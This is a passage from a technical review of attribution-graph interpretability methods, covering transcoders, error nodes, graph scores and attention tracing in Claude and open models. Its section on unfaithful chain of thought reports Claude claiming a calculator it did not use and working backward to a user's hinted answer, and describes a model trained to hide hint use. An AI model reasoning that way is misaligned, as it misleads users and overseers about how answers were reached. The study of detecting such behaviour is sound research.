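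A feature can also score 1 without representing any meaning, as a feature for commas could if it responded equally in all five languages. The attribution graphs partly address this problem because they show multilingual groups in the middle layers for content words, while the circuits for words like "the" remain largely language-specific.

Harrasse and colleagues also swapped the late-layer features that mark the output language. This moved the answer in the new language well up the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually took further changes or a search over swap strengths. They did not run an equivalent of Anthropic's synonym swap, where a meaning taken from English changes the answer in another language.

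The role of English seems to vary with the model and its training. In models Harrasse and colleagues trained, the overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the share of English text in their training data rose. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for a planned Spanish noun respond to the English word, even though English nouns have no gender to help choose between "el" and "la".

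### Attention heads for two-hop questions

In Claude's French graph, an important link between the "antonym" and "large" features runs through attention, which attribution graphs do not explain. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) studied attention directly, without transcoders, in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They used two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, such as one asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country.

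They scored each head $h$ by its importance $I$ on three kinds of question:

$$\text{score}(h) = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

Here "first" is the question about Laver's country, "second" is the question about the capital of Australia, and "both" is the full question. The function $z$ puts the three on a common scale. A high score should therefore indicate a head that matters when the model has to supply "Australia" itself.

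In Llama, 191 of the 5,120 heads ranked in the top 10% for all five languages. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be 0.05. The researchers kept the 70 heads whose removal made the right answer less likely, and separately selected heads that mattered for one language. They replaced each set's output with its average. The table converts their results for the four languages other than English into the factor by which the right answer became less likely.

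| Heads replaced | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all five languages | 5.4 to 7.9 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Specific to the language of the question | 1.1 to 1.4 | 1.6 to 2.5 |
| Random heads from the same layers | at most 1.05 | at most 1.02 |

Doubling the output of Llama's shared heads also corrected 37% to 52% of the questions the model had answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, compared with about 10% for random heads.

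Kim and colleagues emphasise that the sets of heads for individual languages hardly overlap. In Llama, this is partly because the sets are small. The Korean set has 8 heads and the Japanese set 31, each filtered from a list of 114. Even if the two lists were identical, choosing 8 and 31 heads at random would leave only about two in common, which is how many the final sets share. The separation is better supported in Qwen, where the Korean and Chinese sets, with 87 and 38 heads, share about 11, while the same calculation predicts around 30.

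The shared heads may also do something more general than carry the middle fact, because the score depends mostly on the full two-hop question and could pick out heads that help answer any question. Still, this is good evidence that large open models use some of the same heads across languages, plus extra heads for each language. It supports a weaker version of the claim about Claude, on a different task and in a different part of the network.

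### Familiar names and the default refusal

When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Claude answers that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

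Activating the "known" features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical", but activating the "unknown name" features on that question was not enough to cause a refusal. Most of the interventions needed high strengths. The researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

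*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the same mechanism to explain some invented facts. Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write. The "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse. The paper's explanation, which rests on this one case, is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though Claude did not know the answer.

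Some support predates Anthropic's paper. Ferrando and co-authors used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names, and showed that these features affect whether a model judges itself able to answer. The test with circuit-tracer is more recent but provides much weaker evidence. It is a single-author forum post that was not peer reviewed, and it covers five pairs of real and invented names in English and three in Arabic. The interventions compare the two languages on only three names.

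The experiment used the base version of Gemma-2 2B, which has no default refusal. Given the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model guesses, with golf the most likely answer at 12.1%. The experiment therefore can't test whether familiar names switch off a refusal.

It tests whether features from a known name can change the guess. The author took 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top guess, but at five times it fell to 1.6%. These features presumably include some for basketball, so the result may show only that information about Jordan's sport can be transferred to another prompt. In Claude, the "known" features led the model to name a sport unrelated to Jordan, which is better evidence of a general familiarity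 signal.

A control experiment also gave evidence against a small, specific circuit. Switching off the 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, and switching off the same number of random features lowered it by about 29.

In Arabic, the Jordan features worked at normal strength but failed at double strength, while the Eiffel Tower features still worked at double strength. The Eiffel Tower features promoted Dubai rather than Paris because Gemma's Arabic knowledge was wrong. The author suggests that Arabic circuits are more fragile, but three names are too few to establish a difference between languages. The Jordan measure is also ambiguous because it tracks the Arabic word for "ball", which begins the names of both basketball and football.

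A proper test needs a model trained to decline questions. The Qwen-3 models would be candidates, since they are instruction-tuned and have public transcoders. The claim that refusal is the default would be in doubt if the "can't answer" features stayed inactive on ordinary questions and activated only for unfamiliar names. The claim that recognizing a name inhibits refusal would be in doubt if, across many names, suppressing the features for familiar names did not make the model decline more often than suppressing random features.

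### Working made up to reach a hinted answer

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude actually computed the root of 64. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but its attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third case, the user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

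The next step in the third problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Claude divided the hinted 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8. When the hint changed, Claude's working also changed and always led to the suggested answer. On the square root, Claude got the correct result whatever the hint.

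Varying the hint shows, without a transcoder, that Claude's answer depends on it. Lindsey and colleagues use the graph to make the further claim that Claude reaches its answer by working backwards. They warn that their example is artificial, that they had a clear guess beforehand, and that their method can't explain why Claude attended to the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether graphs of unfaithful reasoning share properties that a program could detect, and outside researchers have studied that question.

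Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They measured properties of each graph, such as how many features it contains and how densely they connect, and trained a classifier on these measurements to predict whether the step was correct. On synthetic arithmetic, the classifier scored 92.5 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 76.5 for the best method without graphs. On school maths problems, the scores were 70.2 and 62.6. The signs of an error differed between kinds of task.

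But correct reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, and an honest attempt can contain a mistake. Claude's written answers of 0.8 for the square root and 0.8 for the cosine look equally tidy. Zhao and colleagues' results show that graphs contain information about errors, but they don't test the claim about Claude.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, traced small circuits for each sentence of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning and compared them with the model's internal representation of the written sentences. They trained the comparison to produce a small distance for reasoning that people had labelled faithful and a large distance for the rest. The table gives the method's accuracy on four sets of questions.

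| Questions | Language model judging the text | Zhao and colleagues' method | Shen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9% | Ran out of memory | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 61.1% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Mathematics | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| Biology | 70.2% | Ran out of memory | 78.0% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the last method's scores for mathematics and biology are the other way round.)

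Shen and colleagues treat the circuits as a record of the model's internal reasoning without checking this by intervening on the model. People assigned the labels by applying set criteria to the written reasoning, and nobody knows independently what the model did internally. The detector's success therefore shows that the circuits help predict human judgements. Testing the detector on scrambled circuits would be more informative, but their main comparison of variants does not include this test.

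In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar avoided the problem of uncertain labels by creating an unfaithful model themselves. They trained Gemma-3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. The trained model scored 98% with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders from the original model and looked for places where the transcoders failed to reproduce the trained model's activity, assuming that training had added new computation there.

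The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, and two features that were inactive in the original model became active on every test prompt. However, the pattern was almost the same for correct and wrong hints, and the part specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change from training. Singhal and Kumar took the similarity as evidence of a general hiding mechanism. It could equally come from changes in answer format, which they say the transcoders can't be used to separate from reading the hint. They used the transcoders to detect unusual activity, so they did not test whether a graph can trace made-up reasoning back to a hint.

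A model like theirs would allow a direct test. Researchers could build graphs for questions where they know the model relies on the hint and for others where they know it calculates, then ask someone who doesn't know which is which to sort the graphs. Graphs that showed ordinary calculation when the model had copied the hint, or backward working when it had calculated, would weaken the claim.

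## What the graphs leave out: reconstruction error and attention

Singhal and Kumar treated their transcoders' failures as a sign that training had changed the model in those places. Ordinary attribution graphs contain the same kind of failure as error nodes, and nobody knows what these nodes represent.

Each error node holds the gap between an MLP's real output $y$ and the transcoder's imitation $\hat{y}$ at one layer and position:

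$$\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}, \qquad y = \hat{y} + \varepsilon$$

The local replacement model adds back the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, the gap between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, so it matches the original model's output even with a useless transcoder. If a transcoder always returned zero, $\varepsilon$ would equal the MLP's whole output, and the graph would contain error nodes and no features.

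Ameisen and colleagues measured their transcoders' normalised reconstruction error, which is roughly the size of the error relative to the variation in the MLPs' outputs. Their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%, although its CLT has three times as many features and more active features per token.

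These reconstruction errors are averages over a lot of text, so they don't show how much a particular answer depends on the missing part. A small error in a direction that determines the next word matters more than a large one in a direction that later layers don't use. To measure that dependence, the researchers score the graph itself.

### Two scores for a graph

Both scores start from the arrows. For each target node $t$, take the absolute values of its incoming arrows and divide them by their total, so that they become shares that add up to 1:

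$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}$$

Multiplying shares along a path gives the strength of that path. Adding up the paths of every length gives each node's total influence on each other node:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Followed backwards from the output $o$, every path ends either at an input token or at an error node, since nothing feeds into those. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from the tokens:

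$$R = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} B_{o,s}}{\sum_{s \in \text{tokens}} B_{o,s} + \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} B_{o,s}}$$

If the graph has several possible outputs, their rows are averaged in proportion to their probabilities.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies both scores to conversations of two to six turns, describes it as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In symbols,

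$$C = \frac{\sum_n I_n \left(1 - \sum_{s \in \text{errors}} \hat{A}_{n,s}\right)}{\sum_n I_n}$$

where $n$ runs over the nodes that receive arrows, and $I_n$ is the influence of node $n$ on the output. The output itself counts with a weight of 1.

A graph with four sources shows how the two differ. The output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from a second error node.

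| Path to the output | Share of influence |
|---|---|
| Prompt, then feature | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Second error node, then feature | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| First error node, directly | 0.30 |

The replacement score is 0.56, because only the first path leads back to the prompt. The completeness score is higher:

$$C = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.7} \approx 0.74$$

It gives partial credit for the feature, although a fifth of the feature's own input is unexplained.

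The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as paths get longer. If errors supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9 at any path length, while the replacement score is 0.81 for a two-step path and 0.66 for a four-step one. This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues compared on the 18-layer model. On one prompt, about how to reach a patent examiner, the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from per-layer transcoders, with the same total number of features, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

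At each step, then, the two kinds of transcoder explained almost the same share. As a rough check, raising each share to the power of the average path length on the prompt about capital cities, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders, gives about 0.60 and 0.40, both close to the measured replacement scores. The lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement is partly luck. But it suggests that the CLT's replacement score is better largely because its paths have fewer steps, which is an advantage only if the original network also uses those shorter paths.

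### What pruning does to the scores

The scores above are for unpruned graphs, which are too big to read. When the researchers prune a graph, they count what they remove as error. Suppose the feature in the example were two features, one supplying 0.6 of the output's input and the other 0.1, each still getting 0.8 of its own input from the prompt. Pruning the smaller one lowers the replacement score from 0.56 to 0.48 and completeness from 0.74 to 0.68.

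Ameisen and colleagues give the real trade-off for a graph of an acronym prompt:

| Influence kept by the node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

At the default setting, the graph a person reads does not explain 30% of the weighted input, even though the transcoder may have explained some of that share.

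In their joint report, Lindsey and colleagues add a pruned node's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before they take absolute values. Removed features that push a target in opposite directions can therefore cancel, which makes the pruned graph look more complete than it would if each removal were counted separately.

The website Neuronpedia scores the small diagrams that people make by grouping features by hand, while Anthropic chose not to score them. According to the glossary of *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia counts only the grouped features as explained. A replacement score of 0.5 therefore means something very different for a hand-made diagram than for an unpruned graph.

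Sparsity can come from training or from pruning, and the joint report compares the two. For a graph of a given final size, the report found it best to train a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph would keep, then prune the rest. Unpruned graphs and very aggressive pruning both did worse.

### Comparing transcoder designs

The same report contains the widest comparison of designs. The teams trained several kinds of transcoder for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens, with roughly equal numbers of weights, and scored them on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders despite having a quarter as many features. The activation function, which decides which features are on, mattered less. The differences on Llama-3.2 1B were similar.

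They also tried two substitutes for a CLT that need fewer computing resources. The first, the skip transcoder, adds a direct linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, exempt from the limit on active features. Skip transcoders imitated the MLPs better than ordinary per-layer transcoders did, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were no better, perhaps because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama, they scored modestly better than per-layer transcoders, but the improvement was smaller than with CLTs. The second substitute, an incremental CLT, shares output weights between features to save memory. It did about as well as per-layer transcoders, and matched CLTs only when the teams added a skip connection.

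The most surprising result came from fine-tuning a skip transcoder for GPT-2 so that the replacement model, without error terms, would give the same predictions as the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained part of the MLP outputs hardly changed (0.226 before, 0.23 after), and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

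A drop of 0.018 in one transcoder is small, and the researchers suggest that they may have put too little weight on imitating each layer. But the stand-in's predictions moved considerably closer to GPT-2's while its graphs became slightly less complete, so a stand-in can evidently match the output better without tracing it better. Draye and colleagues instead trained directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable and noisy, so they went back to minimising reconstruction error as a proxy.

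The published scores are not strictly comparable, because the models and prompts differ.

| Model | Transcoders | Replacement | Completeness | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | CLT | 0.61 | 0.80 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| The same | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | Skip, before fine-tuning | 0.723 | – | Lindsey and colleagues |
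| GPT-2 | Skip, after fine-tuning | 0.705 | – | Lindsey and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B | CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | Draye and colleagues |

Draye and colleagues' transcoders explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, which is no better than the figure for Claude implies. Yet their graphs score well. Small details of the test can also matter. GPT-2 gives the first token of any text an unusually large vector, so for the joint report the teams put an end-of-text marker before each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

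For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the text of the methods paper gives the reconstruction error but no average for either graph score. So the well-known claims are about the model for which readers have the least information on what the graphs miss.

### Why a high score is weak evidence

The easiest way to get a perfect replacement score is to use no transcoder and treat every neuron as a feature. This leaves no reconstruction error, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* confirms that the score is then 1.0. But such a graph would be useless to a reader, because it has far too many nodes and many of the neurons respond to unrelated things. Replacement scores are therefore meaningful only when reported with the number of active units.

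Transcoders do not always score higher than neurons when the same number of each is active. The same paper compared them at about 10 to 100 active units per token, the range researchers usually use. Transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons cut down to the same number, but another common type of transcoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, did not.

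Neither formula uses the feature labels, so a graph with a wrong label scores the same as one with the right label. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled Claude's addition features from examples of ordinary text, they made numerous mistakes. They labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of what tended to follow it, but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They found out only because they could run all 10,000 sums. They wonder how much worse the labelling must be for something like refusals, where features come in dozens of gradations and no such check exists.

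Using absolute values also hides cancellation between features and errors. Suppose a feature pushes a target up by 5 and an error node pushes it down by 4. The feature's share is 5/9, or 0.56, but the total is only 1, and it would be 5 without the error. So even when the feature's share is more than half, the unexplained part may determine whether the target fires at all.

The scores also count only one kind of omission. A graph normally includes only active features, so it leaves out any the model suppressed, even when suppressing them was the decisive step. For the question about Michael Jordan's sport, the researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. The graph for the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown these features, and their absence would not have lowered its score. Graphs also leave out how the model determines where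 to attend, and the scores don't count that omission either.

Finally, the replacement score is calculated using only the replacement model, so a transcoder that reproduced every layer's output perfectly through a different mechanism from the original model's would still have no error nodes and a score of 1.

### What is inside the error

Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained part "dark matter" and attribute it partly to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. If that were the only cause, the errors would contain ordinary features that a larger transcoder could find. There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from sparse autoencoders, whose errors arise in the same way.

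In preliminary results posted on a research forum, a small team examined reconstruction errors in Gemma-2 2B on a grammar task. After a phrase like "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb must agree with "girls", not "assistants". The team used an older kind of graph, built from autoencoders at every layer. At the last word, they replaced the errors in the residual stream with their average values in all but the last two of the 26 layers. This nearly eliminated the model's preference for the right verb form, giving a score of 0.13 on the faithfulness scale that Arora and colleagues used for neurons, where 1 is the full model.

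They suspected that the errors were needed mainly to compute one feature for plural subjects in layer 18. Restoring that feature to its normal value had no effect. Restoring the 25 most important features in layer 18 raised faithfulness to 0.6, and adding layer 19 raised it to around 0.8. Across layers 16 to 21, restoring as few as three features per layer was enough to recover full faithfulness.

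The team favours the explanation that the model computes some features over several layers in parallel, so an autoencoder trained on one layer has access only to a half-finished feature, which ends up in the error. The results fit this, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the errors contain complete features that the autoencoders missed. The experiment can't distinguish the two very well, because by layer 21 the model has largely computed whether the subject is plural. Restoring the features that represent the result would therefore repair the answer whatever the errors had contained.

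The work also reports that errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most at the last word, and that removing errors from layer 18 onwards, in blocks of four layers, had little effect. So an error's effect depends heavily on where it occurs. Removing errors from the residual stream also did much more damage than removing them from the outputs of the MLPs and attention. That is mildly reassuring for attribution graphs, whose error nodes stand for missing MLP output, although an error in the residual stream can include what the MLPs added earlier.

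The team also showed that the faithfulness measure can easily mislead. It divides by the gap between the full model and a model with everything averaged out, so when that gap is small the ratio becomes very large. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which Gemma was confident, average faithfulness for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. Neither average shows that the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

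In a separate experiment, they trained probes on the error to detect simple facts about a sentence, such as who was speaking, whether it contained "not" and whether it was true. At first these probes did better than probes trained on the model's full activity, which suggested that the error held this information in a purer form. The advantage disappeared when the team used a more reliable training method.

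*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests how reconstruction errors change after an intervention. A graph treats each error as a constant, but in the real model, changing a feature changes the model's activity and therefore the part of it that the autoencoder misses. To isolate this effect, the paper uses the exact values that later features take after an intervention and changes only the error term. The calculation reproduced the model's change almost perfectly when it used the error recorded after the intervention. When it used the old error, the prediction was off by 0.269 logits on average. An error of that size in the gap between two candidate words would change their odds by a factor of about 1.3.

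This means even perfect knowledge of the features would leave a graph's predictions somewhat wrong. A transcoder's errors need not change by the same amount, but the method doesn't keep them constant either. The error nodes make the graph exact for the unmodified prompt, but it starts to become inexact as soon as anyone changes something to test it.

### When the trace stops

Reconstruction errors make most published graphs harder to interpret, and sometimes make them impossible to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitals, that Claude refuses. Features related to refusal are active where the reply begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what in the request triggered the refusal. The researchers don't find this surprising, because a transcoder trained on ordinary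 text will imitate a model badly on such unusual text.

It is an awkward weakness all the same, since unusual prompts are the ones that people most want to examine for safety.

Lindsey and colleagues note in the joint report that ordinary prompts can have the same problem, and one missing feature may be enough to cause it. If a per-layer transcoder lacks its copy in a chain of near-identical features, the graph loses everything before that link. Ameisen and colleagues cite this as an argument for CLTs, which need fewer links.

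Errors weaken negative findings more than positive ones. If a graph shows Texas features feeding "say Austin" features, and suppressing them in the real model changes the answer, error nodes elsewhere in the graph don't invalidate that finding. But when a graph shows no planned rhyme at the line break, the plan may be in the error at that position. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs of Qwen-3 have this weakness, and the patching results for Qwen-3 matter because patching moves the model's whole vector, including the error. Errors also make the strength of a shortcut uncertain. An arrow from an error node to "say Austin" could carry the memorised link from Dallas, more of the Texas step, or something unrelated.

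### Why the model looked there

A bigger transcoder should reduce the reconstruction errors, but it wouldn't help explain attention. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what a head copied from one word to another but not why it attended there.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has direct arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, so it shows that the model said "Sally" because the word came before, but not why the model picked that word over the others. Researchers had already explained this choice in much simpler models, where certain attention heads look for a word that followed an earlier copy of the current word. Because older methods could find this mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues describe their own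 method as a kind of step backward here.

Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same gap. When Claude is asked in which of three years the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it answered "B" because of a feature for text that follows the letter B, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts like these.

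Neither score reflects the problem, because frozen attention is not an error node. A graph of the "Sally" prompt could still have a replacement score close to 1. The same gap affects the claims about open models. In the rhyme studies, the important step in the two Gemma models was which word a handful of heads attended to, and researchers found those heads by patching, not by reading a graph.

### Anthropic's extension to attention

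In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to fill the gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the same kind of formula as ACC++. Before normalisation, a head's attention score combines the vector of the word that is looking (the query) with the vector of the word it might look at (the key), through a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ of the head's weights. Write each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

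$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms that involve a constant or an error}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of a query feature, $a_j$ that of a key feature, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. The researchers sort the terms by size and read off which pairs made the head attend. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs per head, so sorting is essential.

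They also need to know which heads matter for a given arrow. In a transcoder graph, an arrow may cross many layers, and information can pass through a different head at each one or skip the layer. With eight heads per layer, five layers already allow 9⁵, or about 59,000, routes. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues gave up transcoders for these graphs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew arrows only between neighbouring layers. An arrow can then pass through several heads of one layer in parallel, but never through a chain of heads in different layers. The share of an arrow that runs through head $h$ is then

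$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h V_h$ is what the head does to the information it copies, and the last factor is how much it attends from the target's position to the source's.

The drawback is that MLPs no longer have a linear stand-in, so steps through them depend on the other inputs on that prompt, a problem transcoders had removed. The team had tried two other designs that replaced or decomposed the attention layers, but their errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The treatment of attention therefore depends on the treatment of errors, and the team accepted inexact arrows to keep the errors smaller.

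On the "Sally" prompt, the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles at the second "Aunt" with the same kind of features at "Sally". They also generally tended to attend to names. The researchers turned down the aunt-and-uncle feature only where these heads compute their attention, leaving the copied information unchanged. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts.

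They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads take over when some stop attending. When they froze the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

The earlier graph for the French question about the opposite of "petit" had a similar gap, because the step from small to large happened through attention. The new graphs trace that step to a limited set of heads whose attention depends on features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt. When those features were suppressed, Claude began to offer "peu" and "faible", which are closer to synonyms of "petit". This is new evidence for a separate operation for finding opposites, though it covers only French.

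For the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed Claude's choice. But when the researchers traced what had activated the features, error nodes hid the inputs from other words. The graph now shows how Claude found the letter but leaves out most of how it knew the date.

When Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads responded if the colour and the fruit fitted, and another if they did not. Claude did not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, which the team had not expected. Shifting the colour features that these heads read from yellow to red changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 is 23, and the team again saw no clear sign that Claude first computed the sum.

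Kamath and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their method explains the score a head gives to one word, but attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of the other words. Finding out why a head does not attend to a word still takes manual inspection. In the "Sally" example they also ignored word order, which should matter if a text mentions several aunts.

### Attention in open models

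All these case studies are on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and outsiders can't repeat them on that model. When Lindsey and colleagues published their joint report in August 2025, none of the five organisations had reproduced the extension on an open model. In March 2026, Draye and colleagues still held attention fixed in their library and listed attention attribution as an important next step.

Other methods could show whether models in general select what to attend to in the way Kamath and colleagues describe, though they don't check Anthropic's procedure. Neuronpedia's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B include nodes for attention, using OpenMOSS's work, and ACC++ explains, without any transcoder, why heads attend where they do.

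*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the problem by changing the model. It starts from the premise that an ordinary network spreads its attention over so many heads and word pairs that explaining any one arrow becomes unmanageable. The paper trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights drop to zero, then builds CLTs for both the original and the sparse version, with replacement scores above 80%.

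In one example, accounting for 80% of the attention effect took more than forty heads in the original model and five in the sparse model. Over ten pruned graphs from four simple tasks, reaching 90% took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The difference is large, but ten graphs of GPT-2 are a small sample. A simpler circuit in the sparse model also doesn't show that the original model used a simple circuit that was hard to see, because the sparse model may have learned to do the task with fewer heads when retraining required it to.

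## When the stand-in model computes by a different route

A transcoder with a perfect replacement score can still take different steps from the model it imitates. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list in the same order, so you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. A stand-in model is mechanistically faithful if it runs the same algorithm as the original.

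Sparse autoencoders have less of this risk because they describe what a vector contains, and an odd choice of features makes that description clumsy rather than false. A transcoder can give a wrong account of the steps in the model's computation even when each of its features has a clear meaning and its errors on ordinary text are small.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even zero error on the training text would not rule this out, because the transcoder could have learned a different function that goes wrong only on unusual text. They hope that varied training text, and the requirement to match the MLP output at every layer rather than only the final prediction, keep the stand-in close to the model. Olah, a coauthor of the methods paper, again uses sorting to explain the second point, arguing that two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every step are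 probably the same algorithm. Two toy models show the limits of this argument.

### A transcoder that memorises a point

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In each pair, the first neuron handles positive values and the second handles negative ones, and neither depends on any other number in the list. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained to imitate this network learns almost exactly these pairs of neurons.

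Olah then repeats one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, many times in the training data. When $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the transcoder learns an extra feature that adds

$$p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The feature fires on $p$ and writes $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. It would be correct if the network had memorised $p$, but this network treats $p$ like any other input.

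The sparsity penalty leads the transcoder to learn a datapoint feature. The solution with a separate feature for each number has three active features on $p$, one for each 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$ (invented values), the datapoint feature computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2$, which is 1 on $p$ and 0 when only two of the three numbers are 1. Both solutions reproduce $p$ perfectly, so they differ on $p$ only in their penalties. If the penalty is each feature's activation times the length of the vector it writes, it is 3 for the separate features and $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, for the datapoint feature. If the penalty counts active features, it is 3 and 1. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

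The extra feature also distorts the ordinary features for the first three numbers, which rotate so that they stay off on $p$. Someone reading the graph for $p$ would therefore see one feature for a memorised input and no sign of the three separate calculations.

Olah's proposed remedy compares how the two networks respond to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output moves when one nudges each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the original network and the datapoint feature with the invented values have

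$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the original, nudging the first number changes only the first output. In the transcoder, it changes all three. The reconstruction error at $p$ is zero, but the squared differences between the tables add up to 6. Olah adds this sum to the training objective. Calculating whole Jacobians would be too expensive for a real model, so the method measures the mismatch along a random direction $v$, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant $K$:

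$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|^2$$

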